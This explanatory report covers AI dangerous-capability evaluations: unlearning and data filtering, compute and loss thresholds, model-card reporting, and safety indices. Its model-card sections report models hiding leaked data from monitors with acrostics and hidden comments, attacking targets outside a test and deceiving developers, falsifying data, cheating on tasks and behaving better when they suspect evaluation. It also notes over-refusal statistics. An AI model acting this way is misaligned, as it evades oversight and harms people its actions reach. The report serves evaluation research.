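Yi 34B's score fell 44.6 points on hazardous biology, to near the 25% expected from guessing, but only two points on MMLU, a set of general exam questions. This is good evidence that a hazard test can measure something separate from general ability, even though the two had risen together. However, some of the loss was unintended, because the models also got worse at MMLU's questions on virology and computer security.

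The knowledge was also fairly easy to recover. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2024) restored most of the hazardous capability by fine-tuning an unlearned model on ten unrelated examples. The model can't have learned virology from those, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. A low score after unlearning is therefore weak evidence about the risk from an open-weight model, since anyone can fine-tune it.

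Filtering the training data keeps the model from learning hazardous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might be hazardous, then checked the flagged ones with a classifier. The filtering added less than 1% to the total computation. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier defences could withstand.

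The filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. An attacker who already has the right papers could therefore get a filtered model's help with them. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, and a much stronger model might work out some of the missing material from the ordinary biology it had learned.

Anthropic's result from the same year was more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Anthropic removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin over chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which Anthropic describes as a 33% reduction. Scores on general knowledge and coding stayed about the same. But even the unfiltered model had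 so little harmful knowledge that the experiment couldn't show how well filtering works on a model with more.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens from the training data, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. This did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. Filtering worked better as models grew, and for the largest models it reduced medical ability as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 7,000 would. That is encouraging for larger models, though the largest tested were small by current standards.

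If filtering became common, scores on biological tests would correlate less with general capability, because some of the most capable models would score low. An analyst would then need to know which developers filter before concluding that a test had stopped working. Filtering is much less promising for cyber and autonomy, where the dangerous skills come largely from ordinary programming.

### Training compute as a measure of danger

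If hazardous capabilities mostly rise with general capability, regulators could skip the hazard tests and limit general capability itself. The EU's AI Act does something close to this. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

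A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the line. With 120 billion parameters and the same text, training takes 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above it. A company can make this calculation before training starts, when there is no model to test.

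Ren and colleagues' data give the approach some support. Among base models, training compute had a rank correlation of 96.5% with their capability score. For chat models, the correlation between compute and ordinary WMDP accuracy was 91.1% for biology, 83.0% for chemistry and 85.7% for cybersecurity. In 2024, training compute predicted a model's rank on hazardous knowledge about as well as a dozen capability benchmarks did.

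However, the relationship between compute and capability changes over time. Epoch AI notes that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If a level of capability once took 2 × 10²⁵ operations and better methods cut that to a quarter, a new model could reach it with 5 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold. If the threshold stays fixed, increasingly capable models will fall below it each year, and the Commission will have to lower it or designate those models individually to cover them.

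Compute also doesn't measure what a model learned. The filtered and unfiltered models in an experiment like *Deep Ignorance* can have the same number of parameters and train on the same amount of text, so their compute is identical even though the filtered model has learned much less about biological threats.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

Pachocki proposed a different general measure on 22 November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large body of data. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

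loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss.

Lower loss and perplexity are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%.

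Developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea a week later and called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that developers kept to it.

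Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient training method, and over benchmarks because it doesn't saturate. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that reductions in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

Loss can also show a change in the rate of progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The recent rate is less certain because it comes from only a few models. Toby Ord suspects the change of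 slope is a measurement artefact, according to Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

The main weakness of loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress in that period came from later training.

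### Kaplan's reply for Anthropic

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but described three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

First, it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the general capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, gives these figures for four OpenAI models.

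| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the general capability index. Kaplan chose these models to make his point, so they don't show how often loss and general capability diverge. But o3 did far better than GPT-4o on the Virology Capabilities Test even though their losses were almost the same, so dangerous capability followed the index in at least one case.

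Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure. They could change the training set-up in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker, and so stay within a limit while giving up almost nothing. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because each company measures loss on its own private code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that this makes the companies' scales incomparable. According to oaoage, only the slopes of the curves can be compared. A shared public test set would put the companies on the same scale, but developers could train on it.

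The third objection is that companies that could no longer improve pretraining under a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A model rewarded for high scores can learn to get them in ways its developer didn't intend. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, says that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit could therefore increase the risk from a model's propensities while its measured loss stayed the same.

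Measuring loss on a company's own code would probably also miss most of the effect of filtering. A model that had never read about dangerous viruses could predict code as well as one that had, so both would fall on the same side of a limit on loss.

Kaplan wants to keep using loss and also track three other things: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Overall capability would capture the gains that loss misses. Tracking how well a model evades monitoring would require a dangerous-capability evaluation, because two models with the same overall capability could differ in how well they hide what they are doing.

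## Reporting the scores in model cards

Most people outside an AI company see its test results only in a model card, the document a developer publishes with a new model. A card covers dangerous capabilities, refusals, alignment and sometimes ordinary ability, mostly in percentages. The reader has to work out for each table whether a higher number is good or bad.

### Where the results are

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a model card in the first days of September 2026, and the two companies arrange their results differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later and revised it several times that month.

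| Kind of result | Anthropic's card | OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Chapter 2 (biology, chemistry, autonomy) and Chapter 3 (cyber) | Chapter 10, "Preparedness" |
| Refusals and resistance to attack | Chapter 4, "Safeguards and harmlessness", and Chapter 5, "Agentic safety" | Chapter 4, "Model Safety", and Chapter 5, "Robustness" |
| Alignment | Chapter 6, with the overall risk judgement in Chapter 2 | Chapter 8, with Chapter 9 on how easily people can monitor the model |
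| Ordinary ability | Chapter 8 | Mostly in the launch announcement |

Anthropic kept the same order for the first six chapters of its November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card chapter by chapter.

Chapter titles are only a rough guide to what a test measures. For example, Anthropic's "Agentic safety" chapter includes a dangerous-capability test of how well a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign. The score fell within the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seems saturated and the targets were simulated people. The alignment chapter also includes capability tests, such as whether the model can complete a secret side task without detection. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at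 this, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

Biology tests appear in two chapters. Chapter 2 reports a test of whether the model can predict which variants of a virus shell will package properly, and Chapter 8 reports tests of protein design and organic chemistry. A drug company would want all of these skills, so the choice of chapter depends on how Anthropic intends to use the result.

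The reader also needs to know which version of the model was tested each time. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards" can't refer to refusal training, because Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The helpful-only version is a third configuration. Anthropic names the version in each section, but two scores from the same card may still be for quite different products. The same applies to the newer pair, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as one underlying model with two levels of protection.

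### When "better" means more dangerous

OpenAI labels most of the safety tables in the Astra card "higher is better" or "lower is better". In the tables on harmful requests and jailbreaks, a higher percentage means the model gave a safe response more often. The table on workplace tasks reports the rate of unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, so a lower percentage is better. Astra's rate was 3.4%, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

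The label "lower is better" means something different in the chapter on dangerous capabilities. One biology test asks the model to predict which mutations will appear as a virus and its bacterial host evolve together, and OpenAI applies the label to the error of those predictions. A lower error means the model is more capable and closer to the threshold for extra protections, which OpenAI set at 9.40. Astra scored 13.13 and a helpful-only version scored 12.58, so the version with the "better" score is slightly more worrying.

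The captions of the other new biology tables omit the direction of the scores, although a higher score in those tests means a more able model. "More able" and "safer" would be clearer labels than "better" because they would still make sense if someone copied the table into a news story.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, similarly doesn't say whether higher or lower cybersecurity scores are better. In the alignment table, five of the six rows are marked "lower is better", but the sixth, "Impossible ExploitGym", reads 100.0% with no label. A reader might assume that lower is better there too and conclude that Astra failed completely. The 100% is probably a perfect score, since OpenAI says elsewhere that Astra never cheated when the task was impossible, but readers can't confirm this from the table.

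### The same score as an achievement and a hazard

OpenAI's announcement opens with Astra's best results. The model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of browser exploits. The system card includes the same ExploitBench score in its chapter on severe risks, as part of the case that Astra has reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks.

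Both uses are accurate, since defenders and attackers need much the same skills. The announcement explains the danger in its cybersecurity section, but someone who reads only the opening would think ExploitBench was another test of general intelligence.

The card also gives more detail about what the 100% means. OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if the model manages to run its own code in at least one of five attempts, so a perfect score doesn't mean the model succeeds on every attempt.

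The card gives evidence for OpenAI's suspicion that Astra had learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from the following year, and used that instead. On flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, according to the announcement. The drop from 100% to 39.0% doesn't measure contamination, because the newer flaws may be harder and OpenAI may have scored them differently. But comparing the two models on new flaws gives better evidence of a real gain than Astra's perfect score does.

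The announcement uses ExploitGym, another test of writing exploits, to measure both capability and behaviour, so "Astra's ExploitGym score" could refer to either result. The capability score is how often the model breaks into its assigned target. Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%. For the behaviour test, OpenAI planted an easier but forbidden target, known as a honeypot, near some of the hardest tasks. Astra attacked it in 0.0% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2%.

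The honeypot rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 48.2% in the announcement but 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort in the card. The announcement's figure is lower even though a note there says that scores are the maximum at any effort. OpenAI may have picked the best result, used another version of the test, or run it again. Scores can also change after publication. The announcement gives Astra 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical advice, but the card gives 64.7% because OpenAI corrected a faulty configuration on 22 September. Anyone who cites a score should give the document and its date.

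### More capable, better behaved and riskier

Astra's Critical rating describes what the model can do, but a reader could easily mistake it for a finding that the model behaves worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra behaves better in most of OpenAI's tests. It writes more working exploits than Sol but attacks fewer unauthorized targets.

That improvement depends on the situation. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Its actions included writing malicious code for an open-source project and inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment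 might be simulated, so the rate in real use could be lower. Even so, the zero on OpenAI's honeypot test doesn't represent Astra's behaviour in general.

Better behaviour doesn't always mean less risk. In its automated audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 misbehaved less than Mythos 5 but slightly more than Claude Opus 5. In the model card that reports this result, it also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low".

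One way for both to be true is that risk depends on more than how often a model misbehaves:

risk ≈ rate of harmful attempts × chance of success × chance that nobody stops it × size of the harm

Suppose an old model attempts something harmful in 1 task out of 1,000, and 1% of those attempts would succeed undetected. A new model makes half as many attempts, but 5% of them would succeed undetected. The rate of undetected harm rises from 1 in 100,000 tasks to 1 in 40,000, even though the new model attempts harm less often. Companies also tend to trust a more capable model with more important work, which increases the size of the possible harm.

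Anthropic gives a different reason for its decision, which is that it had become less certain of its own assessment after recent disclosures that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Suppose an audit suggests that a model does something seriously harmful once in a million tasks, but there is a 1% chance that the audit missed a problem and the true rate is one in 1,000. The expected rate is then about 11 in a million. If new incidents raise the chance of a missed problem to 10%, the expected rate rises to about 100 in a million. Halving the measured rate would have almost no effect on the expected rate, because nearly all the risk comes from what the audit might have missed.

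A model card should report the behaviour score and the risk judgement separately, and explain what changed the judgement. Otherwise, readers may take "alignment improved" and "alignment risk rose" for measurements of the same thing and think they contradict each other.

### Refusals in the biology scores

OpenAI ran four tests of whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological threat. For each, it reports the raw score and a "refusal-adjusted" score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. The adjusted score is the top of the possible range described earlier. The table adds refusal rates and refusal-corrected scores calculated from OpenAI's figures.

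| Test | Raw score | Refusals counted as correct | Refusal rate | Refusal-corrected score | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 7.3% | 60.2% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA (published protocols) | 41.4% | 45.4% | 4.0% | 43.1% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.4% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished protocols) | 48.4% | 63.5% | 15.0% | 57.0% | 36.4% |

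The tacit knowledge test is the only one where refusals change the verdict. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, for a raw score of 63.3%, which is below the 80% threshold. But it refused or partly declined 16 questions, and it got 38 of the other 44 (86.4%) right. OpenAI treats the model as above the threshold, like its recent predecessors.

Counting refusals as correct can overstate a model's capability. If a new version of a model knows as much as the old one but refuses twice as many questions, its adjusted score goes up. OpenAI warns that this is the main reason for the very large jump in some of Astra's scores. Because the adjusted score is an upper bound, it is a cautious basis for deciding whether to add safeguards, but it is a poor way to compare two models with different refusal rates.

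Astra's model card gives three scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI reports 55.8% and an adjusted score of 63.1%. SecureBio, which ran the questions itself on a pre-release version and left out refusals, reports 57.8%. All three are well above the expert average, so they lead to the same conclusion. However, a journalist who compared SecureBio's score for one model with OpenAI's adjusted score for the next could report a five-point rise even if the two models were identical.

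Refusals don't explain every low score. On a test of predicting which designed proteins would bind to a target, Astra scored 0.0%, down from 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A helpful-only version of Astra also scored 0.0%, so refusal training was probably not the cause. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because some interim versions of the model had found a clue to the answer format in a variable name. A zero from a model that is stronger at nearly everything else is a good reason to check the test before drawing conclusions about the model.

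### Low scores and good character

A model can look honest because it is bad at hiding what it does. In ShadeArena, one of OpenAI's monitoring tests, models had a secret side task of leaking confidential figures in a document. A second model read the first one's actions and tried to spot the leak. It caught Astra more often than it caught GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra got the better score. Both models had leaked the same figures, but Astra usually put them in conspicuous hidden comments on a web page, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and picture captions. OpenAI says that Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding the violation, and that it was no less intent on hiding it.

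The next model could score worse because it is more skilled, even if its character hasn't changed. Declining to leak the figures would be much better evidence of a model's honesty than leaking them clumsily.

A low reported rate of misbehaviour can also mean that the monitor missed some of it. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a fall of 53%. But the monitor relied on the model's chain of thought, which reveals less in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's bad actions and only 42% of Astra's, the flags would have fallen from 73 to 34 without any improvement in behaviour.

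That probably isn't the whole explanation. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the chain of thought, and the honeypot test, which counts actual attacks, also showed a large improvement. A report of flagged behaviour should still give the monitor's detection rate for each model, so that readers can tell whether a model took fewer bad actions or the monitor caught fewer of them.

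Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given this level of awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. With 10,000 runs, the 0.17% is a precise measurement of Astra's behaviour in this test, but it doesn't show how Astra behaves elsewhere.

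### Ability scores filed under safety

Anthropic's model card includes BBQ, a test for social bias, in its chapter on safeguards and harmlessness. Only the ambiguous questions clearly belong there, because the other half, BBQ Disambiguated, mostly tests reading comprehension.

Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used BBQ Disambiguated as a safety metric. This is a problem because a model can answer the questions correctly just by reading carefully, so better readers score higher. For example, a story might mention a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a taxi with a phone, followed by a question about which of them was uncomfortable using it. In the ambiguous version, the answer isn't in the story, so a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. The disambiguated version adds that the grandson was struggling with the app, so a model can find the answer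 in the text.

Averaging accuracy across the ambiguous and disambiguated questions can hide a decline. If a new model's accuracy falls from 90% to 85% on the ambiguous questions but rises from 70% to 95% on the disambiguated ones, its average rises from 80% to 90%. The developer could then announce a ten-point improvement in fairness even though the model guesses from stereotypes more often. Accuracy on the disambiguated questions is still worth reporting next to the bias score as a check on ability, since a model that avoids stereotypes by never committing to an answer isn't much use.

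OpenAI places HealthBench between the chapters on robustness and hallucinations, and describes it as an evaluation of both performance and safety. Anthropic reports the same test under capabilities. Neither choice is wrong, because a better medical answer can protect a patient, but OpenAI's placement makes a gain in medical knowledge look like a result of safety work. OpenAI does adjust HealthBench Professional scores for answer length, but no such adjustment removes the effect of general ability. Longer answers tend to meet more of the marking criteria, which inflates scores, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so by this formula the adjustment lowered its score by about 3.5 points.

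Scores on hallucination tests depend on ability as well as honesty. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, a model with 50 right and 20 wrong out of 100 gets 30, and a model that answers more often, with 55 right and 26 wrong, gets 29, even though it gives 30% more wrong answers. A developer could also raise the net score by giving a model more factual knowledge, without making it any more likely to decline questions it can't answer correctly. Model cards can show these differences by reporting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

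### What a card should report

McCaslin and colleagues published a reporting standard in 2025 called STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. They wrote it for chemical and biological benchmarks, but most of it would work for other dangerous-capability tests. It asks developers for information in six areas:

1. **Relevance to a threat:** what danger the test concerns, what result would be worrying, and a sample question.
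2. **Construction and marking:** how many questions there are, who wrote them, and how the developer marked the answers.
3. **Elicitation:** which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards, tools and prompts.
4. **Performance:** the scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty.
5. **Baseline:** how people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison.
6. **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded and how the results led to that conclusion.

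OpenAI's account of the tacit knowledge test meets much of this standard. It includes the number and type of questions, the stage of an attack they concern, the effect of refusals, the threshold and the verdict. OpenAI doesn't report how many experts produced the 80% baseline, but it does explain that the baseline is a consensus, based on the most common expert answer to each question. A consensus usually scores higher than a typical individual, so it's harder to beat. The thresholds for the other three tests come from the 80th percentile of individual experts, so "above the expert baseline" means different things within the same chapter.

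Developers find the first and last areas hardest, because they have to say in advance what would change their minds. Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biological threshold, which concerns replacing rare expertise. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, but they rated no team's plan above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks for "clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Without that clarity, developers can report a modest rise in each card and conclude that the model is still below the threshold.

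A complete report can still describe a bad test. STREAM also doesn't cover tests of behaviour, so the table below applies the same ideas to both capability and behaviour results. The model, Tern 4, and its figures are invented.

| Test | What it measures | A higher score means | Safeguards | Score | Refusal rate | Baseline | Threshold, set in advance | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
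| Virology questions | Knowledge of laboratory problems | More dangerous | Off (helpful-only) | 46% | 1% | Experts: 22% | 22% | Cannot rule out help to novices, so keep the filter |
| Same virology questions | What ordinary users can get | More dangerous | Refusal training and filter on | 9% | 81% | Helpful-only version: 46% | None | Safeguards block most answers; no sign of lower ability |
| Simulated company network, 32 steps | Carrying out a whole attack | More dangerous | Off (helpful-only) | 11 steps on average, 17 at best | 0% | Expert: 32 steps in 20 hours | Any complete attack | Below threshold on an undefended network; repeat in three months |
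| Harmful requests | Tendency to refuse them | Safer | Refusal training on, filter off | 96% refused | 96% | Previous model: 93% | At least 95% | Meets target; says nothing about ability |
| Harmless requests on the same topics | Tendency to refuse needlessly | Less useful | Refusal training on, filter off | 7% refused | 7% | Previous model: 4% | At most 5% | Misses target |
| Impossible coding tasks | Tendency to cheat | Less safe | Usual training, no monitor | 2 of 400 runs | 0% | Previous model: 24 of 400 | None | Cheating is rarer here; true rate could be as high as 1.8% |
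| BBQ Disambiguated | Reading ability | More able | Usual training | 94% | 0% | Previous model: 88% | None | Report with general ability |

The two virology rows reflect the same knowledge. With safeguards on, Tern 4 answered only 19% of the questions, but it got about 47% of those right (9 out of every 19), which is almost exactly the helpful-only score. The two rows on requests show that Tern 4's refusal rate is three percentage points higher than its predecessor's for both harmful and harmless requests, so it may have become more reluctant in general without getting any better at telling the two apart.

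## Combining the scores in leaderboards and indices

A model card can run to hundreds of pages, and few readers will read a dozen of them to compare models. Leaderboards and indices instead give each model a rank or a single number. Whoever builds one has to decide which tests to include, whether a higher score on each test counts as better or worse, and how much weight each test gets. If the tests cover both dangerous capabilities and behaviour, these decisions can determine which of two models looks safer.

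### Two models and four rules

Suppose model A scores 80 out of 100 on a dangerous-capability test and refuses 90% of harmful requests, while model B scores 40 and refuses 60%. An index could combine each model's two results in at least four ways.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Looks safer | Question the rule answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ability and refusal (higher is better) | (80 + 90) / 2 = 85 | (40 + 60) / 2 = 50 | A | Which model gets higher marks? |
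| Average of inverted ability and refusal (higher is better) | (20 + 90) / 2 = 55 | (60 + 60) / 2 = 60 | B | Which model does better if a point less ability is worth a point more refusal? |
| Ability × share not refused (lower is better) | 80 × 0.1 = 8 | 40 × 0.4 = 16 | A | How much harmful help does a user get by asking once? |
| Ability alone (lower is better) | 80 | 40 | B | How much help could somebody get after removing the safeguards? |

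The plain average is a mistake because it adds a score where higher means more dangerous to one where higher means safer. If A's hazardous ability rose to 100, its average would rise from 85 to 95. A model C with an ability of 85 and a refusal rate of 55% should come last, because it is more able than both A and B and refuses less than either. The other three rules do put it last, but the plain average gives it 70, well ahead of B.

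Inverting the ability score corrects its direction, but the index's designer still has to choose the weights. If refusal has a weight of w and inverted ability a weight of 1 − w, A scores 20 + 70w, while B scores 60 whatever the weight. A scores higher than B when w is above 4/7, or about 57%. The designer can't determine from the test results whether the weight should be 50% or 60%.

Multiplying ability by the share of requests not refused gives a number with a practical meaning. If ability is the share of hazardous questions a model can answer correctly, somebody who asks 100 of them once each gets 8 correct answers from A and 16 from B. This assumes that the models refuse the questions they know as often as the ones they don't. It also assumes that the user gives up after one refusal. If the user can try each question n times, and the attempts are independent, then

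help obtained = ability × (1 − refusal rateⁿ).

With six attempts, the user gets about 37 correct answers from A and 38 from B. With seven, the figures are 42 and 39, and A becomes the more dangerous model. With many more attempts, the result approaches the model's ability, which is also what someone gets by removing the refusals from a downloaded model. The one-attempt figure is a reasonable guide for a hosted model whose developer suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests, but ability alone is a better guide for a model with public weights.

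### An average of six behaviour tests

The Center for AI Safety, which helped publish the Virology Capabilities Test, runs a dashboard with separate leaderboards for text ability, vision and risk. The risk leaderboard ranks models by a Risk Index from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The index is the average of scores on six tests, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

| Test | What a higher score means |
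|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | More useful answers to dual-use biology questions |
| Agent Red Teaming | Less resistance to jailbreaks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | More overconfidence on hard academic questions |
| MASK | More deliberately false answers under pressure |
| MACHIAVELLI | More deception and exploitation in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | More harmful actions in text adventure games |

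Five of these clearly measure behaviour or safeguards. The virology test comes closest to measuring dangerous capability, but lower scores are better, and a model that declines its questions should score low however much virology it knows. The Risk Index is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do with a stolen model. The newsletter also calls it a "risk capabilities index", which could easily make readers think it is a good guide to this.

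In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score on the Risk Index, 33.6, and the Center for AI Safety described it as the safest frontier model. It also came second on average on both capability leaderboards. Gemini 3 Pro came first on both and ninth on the Risk Index. Publishing the rankings side by side lets readers see that a model can be among the most capable and the best behaved at once, which they couldn't learn from the Risk Index alone.

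Most of the six tests measure something other than general knowledge, which makes the index harder to improve just by training a stronger model. Ren and colleagues had found that scores on MACHIAVELLI barely changed with capability. But a stronger model can improve its miscalibration score just by answering more questions correctly. Suppose a model always says it is 90% confident and gets 10% of the questions right, a gap of 80 points. If a stronger version gets 50% right and still says 90%, the gap falls to 40. By this simple measure of miscalibration, the Risk Index would improve by almost seven points.

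An average also lets a good result on one test make up for a bad result on another. A score of 33.6 could come from six results of 33.6, or from three zeros and three results of 67.2. Each subject's weight depends on how many tests happen to cover it. Two of the six tests place the model in text-based games or scenarios, so together they count for a third of the index, twice as much as virology.

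### An index that counts ability against a model

*AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports on a platform that also publishes a "Risk Index" but calculates it from separate capability and safety scores. The platform scores each model on both in four domains: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. The index rises with capability and falls with safety. If a new model knew much more hazardous biology than its predecessor and refused just as often, this index should rise, while the Center for AI Safety's might not change.

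In the platform's early results in 2025, models trained to reason at length before answering scored far higher on capability than other models, but about the same on safety. An index of safety scores alone would have shown almost no change, even though people who got past the safeguards could do more with the newer models.

The platform also identifies the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe, a comparison that requires no weights. In the earlier example, only C would be listed, because it is more capable than A and B and refuses less than either. Without C, both A and B would be listed, since A is more capable and B is less safe. The method can identify models that are plainly worse than others, but it doesn't rank two models when one is more capable and the other is less safe.

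In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A single index covering all four domains could have hidden this difference, because gains in one domain would have masked the lack of progress in another. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform on 19 July and announced on 12 August that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

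On the first version, the highest index in each domain had risen by between 17% and 50% in a year. A severalfold rise is so much larger that it could come partly from changes to the tests or the formula. The simplest way to check is to recalculate older models' scores with the new version. If those scores also rise severalfold, the increase comes mostly from changes to the index rather than from more dangerous models.

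### Harmful answers and needless refusals

FORTRESS, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, tests models' safeguards. The paper *Fortress* contrasts the benchmark with WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test, which measure what a model knows. Experts wrote harmful prompts on subjects such as chemical weapons, terrorism and financial crime, and paired each with a harmless prompt on a similar topic.

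Each harmful prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer contains information a criminal could use. Three language models judge the answer, deciding each question by majority vote. An answer that gets a yes on three questions out of six scores 50%. A model's Average Risk Score is its average over all the harmful prompts, and its Over-Refusal Score is the share of harmless prompts it refuses. Lower is better for both. The leaderboard ranks models by the risk score and shows the over-refusal score beside it.

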